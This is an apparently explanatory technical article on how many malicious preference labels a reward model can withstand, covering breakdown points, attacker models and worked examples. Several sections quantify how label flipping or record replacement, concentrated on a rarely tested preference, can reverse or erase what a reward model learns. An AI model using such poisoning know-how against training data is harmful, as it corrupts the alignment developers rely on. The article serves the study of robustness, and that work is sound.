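# How many malicious preference labels a reward model can withstand: breakdown points and robust estimation

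## How is a reward model estimated, and how can its labels be corrupted?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers statistically fit the reward model to a large set of these comparisons, then train the language model further to produce responses with high scores.

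Because the reward model is estimated from labels, false labels shift it, and someone who controls enough of them can shift it a long way. Robust statistics, which dates back to the 1960s, studies how estimators behave when part of the data is bad. Its central measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. Preference data are hard to analyze this way because each label is only a yes or a no, and because attackers differ widely in what they can change.

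### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. This is one comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label y that equals 1 if the user preferred A and 0 if the user preferred B.

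To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 as a way to estimate "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

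Here σ is the logistic function, so the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds of preferring the first. Responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and at a gap of 2 the better response wins about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Under this model, honest annotators will pick the lower-scoring response fairly often (12% of the time at a gap of 2), so a surprising label is weak evidence of dishonesty.

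The theory commonly assumes that r is linear, with r = θ·φ. Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response together, typically the activations in the last hidden layer of a language model, and θ is a list of weights to estimate. Liu and colleagues give the length of φ as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice, training usually adjusts φ as well as θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis, and much of the later theory does the same.

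With a linear reward the gap between two responses is θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B), which is θ·x for the feature difference x = φ(A) − φ(B). The probability that y = 1 is then σ(θ·x). This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with x as the input. Its log-likelihood over n comparisons is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ].

Because log σ(z) − log(1 − σ(z)) = z, the sum simplifies to the form that Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) use in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*:

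ℓ(θ) = Σ [ log(1 − σ(θ·x)) + y θ·x ].

The derivative of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z), so the gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (y − σ(θ·x)) x.

The maximum-likelihood fit is the θ at which this sum is zero. Zhu and colleagues show that, with honest labels, its error, measured along the directions in which the data vary, is of order √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons.

Most of what can go wrong is visible in the gradient, where each comparison contributes its feature difference x multiplied by the label minus the predicted probability. If the current θ puts the reward gap at 2, a label that agrees contributes 0.12x, and one that disagrees contributes −0.88x, about seven times as much in the opposite direction. This ratio is e raised to the reward gap, so it grows quickly as comparisons get easier. Flipping a label changes the contribution by exactly x, whatever θ is. An attacker who can only flip labels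 is therefore limited to the feature differences already in the dataset, while one who can also rewrite responses can choose x.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO defines a response's implicit reward as β log(π_new/π_old), where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of that response before and after training and β is a constant. Zhou and colleagues show that if the log-probabilities are linear in φ up to normalisation, the labels follow the same logistic regression on the same x, with β(θ_new − θ_old) in place of θ.

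### One hundred bad comparisons in a thousand

False labels can come from recording errors or from a hired annotator who deliberately marks the wrong response. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats this annotator, who can change only the label, as arguably the most realistic attacker. Stronger attackers inject or replace whole records. This is easier where developers collect preferences from large crowds, a practice that *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) documents for image generators.

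We can compare these attackers with a small artificial example. Suppose response A cites exactly one more source than response B in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the two are otherwise alike. Let φ count the sources. Then x = 1 every time, and θ is a single number, the reward per source. Honest annotators prefer A 600 times. The gradient is zero where σ(θ) = 0.6, so the honest estimate is θ = log(600/400), or about 0.41. Now let the corrupted fraction ε be 0.1, and suppose the attacker wants the reward model to score a response lower for citing more sources.

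**Random flips at a known rate.** This case involves no attacker. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each label flips independently with a probability ε below one half, and that the learner knows ε. With ε = 0.1, the count becomes 580 to 420 on average and θ drops to 0.32. Random flips shrink a preference towards indifference but do not reverse it, and a learner who knows the rate can recover the original 0.6 by computing (0.58 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2). Some data collectors flip labels deliberately to protect annotators' privacy, a scheme called randomised response. Each label flips with probability 1/(1 + e^ρ), where a smaller ρ means more privacy. A flip rate of 10% corresponds to ρ of about 2.2.

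**Huber contamination of labels.** *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) assumes that each label comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary bad one with probability ε. The attacker would make the bad distribution always favour B. With 1,000 labels and ε = 0.1, about 900 honest labels split 540 to 360 and the other hundred go to B, so the total is 540 to 460 and θ is 0.16. About forty of the hundred bad labels have no effect, because they would have favoured B anyway. Random flipping is the special case in which the bad distribution is the honest one reversed. Unlike random flipping, the general version can create a preference where none exists. If annotators are split evenly, random flips leave them split evenly, while a bad distribution that always favours one side moves the split to 55–45.

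**Control of whole annotators.** Suppose twenty annotators label fifty comparisons each, and two of them are dishonest. If those two always choose B, the expected result is again 540 to 460, because they can't choose which comparisons they label. The share of corrupted comparisons also depends on how the work is divided. If one dishonest annotator out of the twenty did a third of the work, 5% of the annotators would be corrupted but 33% of the comparisons would be.

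In **adaptive label-only corruption**, as Zhou and colleagues define it, the adversary inspects the complete dataset and can then change up to εn labels. In the example, it flips 100 labels, all of which favoured A, so the count becomes 500 to 500 and θ becomes zero. Real datasets have thousands of feature directions rather than one, so inspection also lets the adversary look for comparisons with a large or unusual x.

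**Corruption of responses as well as labels.** *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and then rewrite any part of up to εn records. Suppose the attacker replaces a hundred of A's wins with comparisons in which A cites five more sources than B and loses. Solving for a zero gradient now gives θ = −0.26, so the reward model penalises sources. More extreme responses would not help the attacker much. With a difference of fifty sources, θ is only −0.09, because a slightly negative weight is then enough to explain all the planted losses.

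Some attackers can add records but cannot replace honest ones. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) defines this case as (1 − ε)n honest records plus εn arbitrary ones. Adding the hundred planted losses to 900 honest comparisons gives θ = −0.20, a slightly milder effect than replacement. If the hundred records are instead added to a full thousand, they make up 9.1% of the resulting dataset, not 10%.

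| Attacker's power, with ε = 0.1 | Wins for A and B | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600–400 | 0.41 |
| Random flips | 580–420 (expected) | 0.32 |
| Huber contamination of labels | 540–460 (expected) | 0.16 |
| Two annotators in twenty | 540–460 (expected) | 0.16 |
| Any 100 labels, after inspection | 500–500 | 0.00 |
| 100 added records, responses included | 540–360, plus 100 planted losses for A | −0.20 |
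| 100 replaced records, responses included | 500–400, plus 100 planted losses for A | −0.26 |

### Which attacker is stronger

One attacker is at least as strong as another, or includes it, if it can do everything the other can. Huber contamination of labels includes random flips. Adaptive label-only corruption includes Huber contamination, except that the Huber model makes the number of bad labels random (a hundred here, give or take about ten). Adaptive label-only corruption also includes control of whole annotators, provided that those annotators handle the same share of the comparisons. Adaptive replacement of whole records includes every attack in the table. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call it the strong contamination model and use it throughout their survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

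Adding records and flipping labels can't be ranked by strength, despite the order of the rows. The adding attacker did more damage above only because it could write its own responses. If it had to use pairs in which A cites one extra source, adding a hundred losses for A would leave θ at 0.16, while flipping a hundred labels would still bring θ to zero. Each flip replaces an honest label with a false one, which reduces A's lead by two, while each added loss reduces it by one.

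An attacker gains less from seeing the data than one might expect. To produce the drop from 0.16 to zero in the table, it needs the power to overwrite particular honest labels, but it could get the same result on average without seeing the dataset, by committing in advance to flip one in six of the labels that favour A. Blanc and Valiant prove a general version of this. They compare an adaptive adversary, which looks at the sample first, with an oblivious one, which can make the same kinds of change but must commit to them beforehand. Any algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary on n records will also withstand the adaptive one, to within a small error, if it runs on n records drawn at random from a sufficiently larger corrupted dataset. The size of that dataset in their theorem grows with the fourth power of n, so for 1,000 comparisons it is at least on the order of a trillion records.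 They also show that some tasks require a polynomial increase. Keeping a preference dataset secret is therefore a weak defence in principle, but the theorem does not rule out that it helps at realistic sizes.

Papers also use the names of these models inconsistently. In Huber's original model, the adversary does not see the honest data and can only add to them, and Weng and colleagues stay close to this when they apply his mixture to labels. Mandal and colleagues also write "Huber contamination", but their attacker reads the dataset first and may change both responses and labels, which is the strong model of Diakonikolas and Kane. Zhou and colleagues liken their own model to strong corruption, but it covers only labels, which they concede is the easier setting. A guarantee against "10% Huber contamination" may therefore refer to either the attacker who moved θ to 0.16 or the one who moved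 it to −0.26.

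## What does breakdown mean when every label is yes or no?

In the example of 1,000 comparisons, some corruptions only weakened the preference for more sources, one erased it, and two reversed it. We have to decide which of these outcomes counts as a failure before asking how much corruption an estimator can withstand. Statisticians usually say an estimator has failed when an attacker can push its estimate to infinity. This definition works well for means and medians but gives odd results for yes-or-no labels.

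### From Hampel's thesis to a finite-sample definition

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and revised it in a 1971 paper. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that the idea came from studying the influence curve, which describes how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination. The curve is a linear approximation, so he wanted to know how much contamination would make it useless. The simplest answer he could think of was the distance to the nearest "pole", the point where the estimate can become infinite. He credits part of the idea to Hodges, who had written in 1967 about estimators' "tolerance of extreme values".

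Hampel's definition concerned whole distributions, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. Donoho (1982) and then Donoho and Huber (1983) wrote a version for a dataset of n records, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate in roughly this form:

ε*(T, X) = (1/n) · min { m : sup D(T(X), T(X′)) = ∞ }.

Here T is the estimator, X is the honest dataset and D is a distance between estimates. The supremum is the greatest distance an attacker can reach, or approach, over all datasets X′ that differ from X in at most m records. Allowing the attacker to choose any such X′ is called the strong contamination model.

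Suppose five people score a response 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and that they may enter any number. The mean is 5.4. If one person changes the 8 to 8,000, the mean rises to about 1,604, and a larger entry would raise it further. Because one bad record can move the mean arbitrarily far, its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median is 5. An attacker who replaces two scores can move it, but not outside the original range of 3 to 8. Replacing three lets the attacker set it to any value. For n records, the median's breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, then divided by n, which is about one half.

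### Why one half is the limit, and for which estimators

No translation-equivariant estimate of a typical value has a higher breakdown point than the median. Translation equivariant means that adding c to every observation raises the estimate by c, as it should for any sensible estimate. Oja's *Discussion* (2005) of Davies and Gather's paper gives a short version of the argument. Given an even number of observations, one attack adds c to the first half of the data, and another subtracts c from the second half. The first corrupted dataset equals the second with c added to every observation, so the two estimates differ by exactly c. At least one of them must then be c/2 or more from the estimate on the clean data. Since c can be arbitrarily large, corrupting half the data breaks every translation-equivariant estimator.

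The limit doesn't apply to estimators that aren't equivariant. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 75 never moves, so its breakdown point is 1. In another *Discussion* of the paper, He (2005) gives a less obvious example, which clips any estimator's output to lie between −n and n, where n is the number of records. The clipped mean of 1,000 records can't go beyond 1,000, so it never breaks down in the formal sense, although a single bad record can still move it to 1,000. He regards this as violating the spirit of the definition.

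People often justify the one-half limit by saying that if most of the data are bad, nobody can tell the good from the bad. Tyler (2005), also discussing the paper, agrees with Davies and Gather that this reasoning has a clear meaning only where something like equivariance holds. Davies and Gather add that they know of no one who has proved a limit below 1 for a reasonable class of estimators without using equivariance.

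### Where the definition fails for preferences

A false label can't be extreme in the way a score of 8,000 is. If we estimate the share of annotators who prefer A, the answer stays between 0 and 1 whatever the attacker does, so the distance in the definition never becomes infinite. Converting the share to a reward gap makes the definition somewhat more useful, because log-odds can be infinite. In the example with 600 wins for A and 400 for B, θ reaches infinity when the attacker flips all 400 of B's wins. The breakdown point of the Bradley–Terry fit is therefore 0.4 on this dataset, although flipping 101 of A's wins is enough to reverse the preference.

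The number 400 has little to do with the estimator. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, report a result that Christmann proved in 1994 for logistic regression. To make the estimate diverge, an attacker must replace a number of records equal to the dataset's "overlap", which is the smallest number of records whose removal would let some θ predict every remaining label correctly. The overlap depends only on the dataset and is the same for every sensible estimator, robust or not, so we can't use the classical breakdown point here to tell a good estimator from a bad one.

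It also orders datasets the wrong way round:

| Honest wins for A and B | Flips needed to make θ infinite | Flips needed to reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 600–400 | 400 | 101 |
| 900–100 | 100 | 401 |

The clearer preference is easier to "break", in the sense of sending θ to infinity, but harder to reverse. When θ goes to infinity this way, the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, and only its confidence is wrong. With many features, θ can go to infinity without any attacker. A reward model with 4,096 features can fit any labels on 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, so the overlap is zero and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite even on honest data.

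Christmann's "sensible" estimators can't include those that penalise large coefficients. Davies and Gather construct a penalised logistic fit that stays bounded as long as k + 1 of the original records remain, where k is the number of features, so its breakdown point is 1 − k/n. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, proves that any penalty that grows without limit also keeps the fitted coefficients finite on every dataset in ranking problems. In the example, adding θ²/2 to the negative log-likelihood keeps θ between about −5.2 and 5.2 even if the attacker controls all 1,000 labels. The penalised fit would never break down by the classical measure, but 101 flips would still reverse the preference.

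The direction of θ determines which responses a reward model scores higher, and developers usually care more about that than about the size of θ. Croux and colleagues split the coefficients into a direction and a length. The possible directions form a sphere, which has no edge and no point at infinity, so an estimate of direction can never break down in the classical sense. With one feature, the only possible directions are plus and minus. An attacker can flip the estimate from one to the other, which is the worst possible outcome, without producing an infinite value.

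Equivariance doesn't limit the breakdown point for logistic regression either. The proof of the one-half limit needs a transformation of the data that, when repeated, moves every possible estimate arbitrarily far. Adding c to each observation does this for a mean or a median. Davies and Gather show that the natural transformations in logistic regression do not. Flipping every label turns θ into −θ, and flipping them again restores θ. Multiplying the features by c divides θ by c, but leaves θ unchanged if it is zero. A reward model that gives every response the same score therefore meets all the equivariance requirements and has a breakdown point of 1.

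### Counting zero as a failure

Croux and colleagues propose that a logistic fit can fail in two ways. In an explosion, its coefficients go to infinity and every predicted probability becomes 0 or 1. In an implosion, the coefficients go to zero, so the features no longer affect the prediction. They also count contamination by adding records instead of replacing them, which avoids Christmann's result. (Under addition the ordinary likelihood fit can implode but never explode.)

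Counting zero as a failure also restores a limit of one half, at least against attackers who can rewrite responses. Oja considers one attack that multiplies the feature differences in half of the records by c, and another that instead divides those in the other half by c. The two corrupted datasets are identical except for an overall factor of c, so the resulting estimates differ by that factor. As c grows, a nonzero estimate must go to zero or infinity under at least one of the attacks. In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather object that this shows a breakdown only if nobody can distinguish the two corrupted datasets.

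Statisticians disagree about whether an estimate of zero should count as breakdown. Davies and Gather argue that zero plays no special role for an estimator, though it often does for a test. Zero is the right estimate when annotators are indifferent. The case for counting it as breakdown seems stronger for a reward model, because a language model can't learn from rewards that are the same for every response. But it should count only when the honest labels contain a preference.

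Genton and Lucas (2005), in their *Discussion* of the paper, define breakdown more generally, as the point where an estimator no longer carries information about the clean data. Their main example is a time series where each value is θ times the previous one plus noise. A single enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of θ to zero, whatever the true value. Under their definition, an estimator that always returns 75 has broken down before any data are corrupted.

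Their formal version tests whether the set of values that the estimate can still take has shrunk to zero length. This is a problem for yes-or-no labels because a thousand comparisons with x = 1 allow only 1,001 different vote counts, so the set of possible estimates has zero length even before an attack. Genton and Lucas accept that discrete cases need a different measure. Davies and Gather also object that the definition ignores how wrong the estimate is. In their example, a German life insurer forced by law to assume that men live to 75 would notice the effect but survive, while an assumption of 65 would be ruinous, even though neither assumption carries any information about the data.

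The idea behind breakdown is still useful for preferences. An adaptive attacker with 100 flips can turn any honest split between 400/600 and 600/400 into 500/500. Someone who sees a fitted θ of zero and knows that up to 100 labels may be false can't tell which response the honest annotators preferred.

### Counting reversal as a failure

Other definitions depend on direction. Werner describes an "angular breakdown point" that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2018 for classifiers, which counts a classifier as failing when the corrupted coefficients are at least 90 degrees away from the true ones. He considers this unsuitable for ranking and uses a stricter criterion, under which an attacker must reverse the sign of every nonzero coefficient. Doing so can reverse the entire predicted ranking. *Fragility measures for typical cases* applies a similar idea to statistical tests, which break down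 when their significance reverses.

For a reward model, both geometric definitions require too large a change in θ before it counts as breakdown. Suppose θ has a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.1 on admitting uncertainty. Changing the 0.1 to −0.1 rotates θ by only about 11 degrees. Yet it reverses the model's preference between any two answers that are equally accurate but differ in how much uncertainty they admit, which is enough for an attacker who wants to change only that behaviour.

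A limit of one half does exist for directions. Davies and Gather (2006) derive it in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* by considering when an estimate of direction becomes undefined. We can apply their argument to labels. Suppose an estimator must reverse its answer whenever all the labels are reversed. Reversing every label in a 500–500 split leaves the split unchanged, so the estimator can't favour either response there. An honest split of 600–400 is 100 flips away from that tie, and a split of 900–100 is 400 flips away. If a share p of the honest labels favours A, the distance as a share of all labels is |p − ½|, which reaches one half only when the annotators are unanimous. Davies and Gather find the same pattern in data about directions, where the breakdown point can be close to one half for tightly clustered data and must fall towards zero as the data spread out.

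This describes the example better than the classical definition does. How many malicious labels an estimator can withstand depends on how strongly the honest annotators agree, and the comparisons on which they are almost evenly split are the easiest to overturn.

### The whole curve

A single threshold doesn't describe what happens below it. Loh (2023) calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, then turns to bias. The bias curve gives the worst error that an attacker can cause at each corrupted fraction ε. Hampel defined this curve in his thesis just before he defined the breakdown point, the fraction at which the curve becomes infinite.

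In the example, if the attacker can only flip labels, the curve is easy to calculate. Flipping A's wins gives the lowest θ, and flipping B's wins gives the highest.

| Labels flipped | Lowest θ | Highest θ | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 20% | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 2.20 | 1.79 |
| 40% | −1.39 | ∞ | ∞ |

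The classical breakdown point of 0.4 indicates roughly how far linear extrapolation from the honest data works on this curve. As a rule of thumb, Hampel suggests that such extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half of it. Here the slope at zero corruption is 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.17, so the predicted error at 10% corruption is 0.42, close to the actual 0.44. At 20%, the predicted error is 0.83 and the actual error is 0.98. At 30%, the prediction is badly off.

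But the largest error is not always the most harmful. At 10% corruption, it exaggerates a preference that annotators really have, while a slightly smaller error in the other direction erases that preference. A bound on the size of the error guarantees the order of two responses only if the bound is smaller than the honest reward gap between them.

In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) study how to combine many people's complete rankings of several items into one. They measure the distance between two rankings as the share of item pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. This distance can't exceed 1, so no amount of corruption can make the error infinite, and a curve is needed for that reason. For each distance δ, they calculate the smallest amount of corruption that can move the combined ranking by at least δ. This is the inverse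 of the bias curve, which gives the largest error for each amount of corruption.

In one example from Goibert and colleagues, with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the lowest average distance to everyone's rankings. The effect depends heavily on the honest rankings. If people are almost indifferent, a small change can completely reverse the consensus, but if nearly everyone agrees, only a large attack has much effect. When opinion is concentrated on two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items, a small attack can decide which of the two comes first, but changing the consensus further takes a large one. Goibert and colleagues connect this to fake reviews, a small number of which can lift a product above its close competitors. Their remedy is to allow ties between items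 that are nearly equal. This gives an attacker fewer orderings to reverse, but the combined ranking is less detailed.

Machine-learning theory often places breakdown much earlier, where corruption first makes an estimator noticeably worse than it would be on clean data. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) define a breakdown number this way in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*. For their estimator of d coefficients with noise variance σ², it is of order σ²d regardless of how many records there are, so the tolerated share of outliers shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The share shrinks because the estimator's error on clean data keeps falling and fewer outliers, as a proportion of the data, are enough to dominate it. The estimator itself does not become more fragile. When outliers exceed the breakdown number, they prove an error rate equal to the share of outliers, which may be acceptable.

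### Three working definitions

From here on, failure means one of three things. Let θ* be the parameter we would recover from unlimited honest labels, and let θ̂ be the estimate from the corrupted data. In each case, the breakdown point is the smallest ε at which a specified attacker can cause the failure.

An attacker may want to reverse the preference between two particular responses. If x is their feature difference and the honest reward favours the first, then θ*·x > 0, and the attacker succeeds when θ̂·x < 0. The same estimator can have very different breakdown points for different pairs.

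Implosion means the attacker can bring θ̂ as close to zero as it likes, even though θ* is not zero. Every reward gap then vanishes, and all signal is lost.

Error above a stated size means that the distance between θ̂ and θ* exceeds a chosen δ. The choice of distance measure matters too, because an error that is small along the directions where the data vary can be large in other directions. Explosion is the extreme case, in which the attacker can make the distance exceed any δ.

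If we treat the honest estimate of 0.41 as θ*, an attacker who can flip any labels must flip 101 of the 1,000 to reverse the preference for more sources, 100 to remove all signal, and 47 to cause an error above 0.2. So "withstands 10% corruption" can be true or false of this fit, depending on which failure is meant.

All three definitions compare the estimate with honest preferences, which developers can't always observe. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators may contain the same false labels. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulates a linear regression in which 5% of the errors in both the training and test data come from a distribution with extreme outliers. The average test loss did not distinguish the true coefficients from the fitted ones, and was sometimes slightly higher for the true ones. With preference labels, the test loss can systematically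 favor the wrong estimate. If dishonest annotators shift both the training and the test comparisons from 600–400 to 540–460, the corrupted θ of 0.16 will predict the test labels better than the honest 0.41.

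## What fraction of false labels defeats every estimator?

If two opposite sets of honest preferences can lead to the same corrupted dataset, the labels no longer contain the information needed to tell them apart. Every estimator, whatever its loss function, must then return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The calculations below assume unlimited honest labels, so that corruption is the only source of error.

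### One pair of responses

Suppose honest annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p = 0.75, a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. If an adaptive adversary flips a quarter of all labels, choosing only ones that favoured A, the split becomes 50–50. The split would also become 50–50 if honest annotators preferred B with probability 0.75 and the adversary flipped a quarter of all labels from B to A. With slightly more than 25% of the labels, the adversary can make the majority favour the wrong response.

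In general, an adversary who chooses its flips reaches a tie at

ε = p − 1/2.

Under Huber contamination, the adversary doesn't choose which labels to overwrite. If its bad distribution always favours B, A's share falls to (1 − ε)p, which reaches one half at

ε = 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.75, the Huber threshold is one third. It is always 1/p times the flipping threshold, because only a share p of the overwritten labels would have favoured A.

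| Honest preference p | Reward gap | Chosen flips needed for a tie | Huber contamination needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 5% | 9.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 40% | 44.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 49% | 49.5% |

The Huber formula is a special case of a general rule in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). Contamination at rate ε can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). For yes-or-no labels, this distance is the difference between their probabilities of a yes. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.5 apart, so contamination can make them indistinguishable once ε reaches one third, where ε/(1 − ε) equals 0.5.

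Below these thresholds, a simple count of the votes is about as good as any other estimator. In *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, Bateni and Dalalyan (2019) consider estimating the probabilities of several outcomes, such as vote shares in a poll. They prove that the observed frequencies have a worst-case error of order ε plus the usual sampling error, even against an adaptive adversary. For three or more outcomes, they also prove that no estimator achieves a smaller order, even if it uses the true value of ε. For two outcomes, the argument from indistinguishable datasets gives the same limit. So on a single pair, whether the adversary uses Huber contamination or adaptive flipping affects the constant (by a factor of at most two) but not the rate.

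### Why no threshold exceeds one half

Once half the labels are false, no estimator can recover the honest preference, even if honest annotators are unanimous. Above one half, the data can look consistent and still favor the wrong response. Suppose honest annotators prefer response A with probability 0.75, and each label flips with probability 0.6. The observed share for A is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. An honest probability of 0.25 with a flip rate of 0.4 also gives 0.45, so the share alone can't show which response honest annotators prefer.

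The same symmetry holds for all comparisons at once. Reward weights θ with a flip rate of ε produce exactly the same distribution of labels as −θ with a flip rate of 1 − ε. Flipping every label, for example, gives the dataset that honest annotators with reversed values would have produced, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A learner who knows the flip rate can correct for it even when it exceeds one half. Otherwise, the only reason to prefer θ to −θ is the usual assumption that ε is below one half, which has to come from outside the dataset. If flipping is uniform, a modest number of comparisons with trusted labels could replace that assumption.

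Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about linear regression, where the responses are numbers instead of yes-or-no labels, in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*. If half of the responses follow one linear rule and half follow another, nothing in the data shows which rule is true. Even finding both rules is computationally hard. For preferences, this means that if half of the annotators organise to vote consistently by their own reward function, the data will look the same as a sincere disagreement between two groups.

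### Small shifts in probability can be large shifts in reward

The thresholds so far concern which response wins. The size of the reward gap is more sensitive to false labels when p is near 0 or 1. The gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so a small change in p changes the gap by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This multiplier is 4 at p = 0.5, 5.3 at p = 0.75 and 101 at p = 0.99.

If honest reward gaps can be as large as B, the largest multiplier is

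1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B).

The factor 1/γ is about 9.5 for B = 2 and 150 for B = 5. Zhou and colleagues note that it appears in nearly all published error bounds for learning from Bradley–Terry preferences. They say it is missing from Mandal and colleagues' bound because of a mistake in the proof.

Flipping 0.1% of the labels on a pair changes the estimated reward gap by about 0.01 if the true gap is 2, and by about 0.15 if it is 5. When the gap is 5, honest annotators disagree with the majority only 0.67% of the time, so an adversary who flips those dissenting labels makes the estimated gap infinite.

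Reversing a pair with a gap of 5 would still take more than 49% of its labels, but far fewer flips can reverse a pair whose order the reward model infers from easy comparisons. Suppose annotators compare A with C and B with C equally often, but never compare A with B. With honest labels, A beats C 99.33% of the time (a gap of 5) and B beats C 98.90% of the time (a gap of 4.5), so A should score 0.5 higher than B. An adversary who flips just over 0.43% of the A–C labels, or about 0.2% of the dataset, makes A look worse than B. No estimator can avoid this, because if B were really better by 0.5, the same attack on the B–C labels would produce the same data. Had annotators compared A and B directly, their honest split would have been 62–38, and reversing it would have taken about 12% of the A–B labels.

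### Concentrating a small budget

A reward model learns many preferences from one pool of comparisons, and an adversary doesn't have to attack them all. Suppose there are 100 independent feature directions, such as politeness or the number of sources cited, and each is tested by 1% of the comparisons. In every direction, honest annotators prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 0.75.

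Reversing all 100 preferences takes just over 25% of the labels, as it does for a single pair. Reversing just one preference takes just over 25% of the labels in that direction, or about 0.25% of the dataset. With 100,000 comparisons, 250 flips in that direction would produce a tie. If the adversary spread those flips evenly instead, each direction would lose two or three votes in a thousand and each gap would fall by about 0.01.

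To erase a preference, an attacker must falsify a fraction m(p − 1/2) of all labels, where m is the share of comparisons that test the preference and p is the share of honest labels on those comparisons that favor it. The easiest preferences to erase are those that few comparisons test and on which annotators are nearly split. With 4,096 equally covered directions and p = 0.75, erasing one would take about 61 false labels per million.

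No estimator can undo this attack from the labels, because the labels in the attacked direction look the same as they would if annotators were indifferent, or if they preferred the opposite response and an adversary had attacked that preference. The other 99 directions are independent, so they provide no information about this one. As on a single pair, an adversary who adds records would need about twice as many as one who flips labels, or 0.5%. Adding records would also leave a clue, since the attacked direction would account for about 1.5% of the comparisons.

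*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to systems that learn from a fixed record of actions and numerical rewards. If there are d combinations of situation and action, at least one makes up no more than 1/d of the data. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data can spend its whole budget on that combination and raise its average reward by as much as dε. The learner then can't tell whether the action is the best choice in that situation or only looks best because of the corruption. Zhang and colleagues prove that, over H successive decisions, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order than dHε compared with the best policy. They conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. Letting the learner design the data collection in advance doesn't help, since even the most balanced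 design gives each combination only 1/d of the data.

The proof still works if the adversary corrupts only the rewards, and if it chooses its attack before the data exist. The same is true of the 100 directions, because the adversary's advantage there comes from concentrating all its corruption on one direction rather than from inspecting the data.

### Choosing the comparisons changes the rate

We can measure the error across the whole dataset by the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and honest reward gaps on each comparison. This is the data-weighted norm of the error in θ. Concentration still matters under this norm, but less, because an error in a rare direction contributes little to the norm.

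With p = 0.75, an adversary with budget ε can erase a preference that a share m = 4ε of the comparisons test. Since the honest gap there could be 1.10 in either direction, the safest estimate is zero, which is wrong by 1.10 in both cases. The data-weighted error is therefore at least

1.10 × √(4ε) ≈ 2.2√ε.

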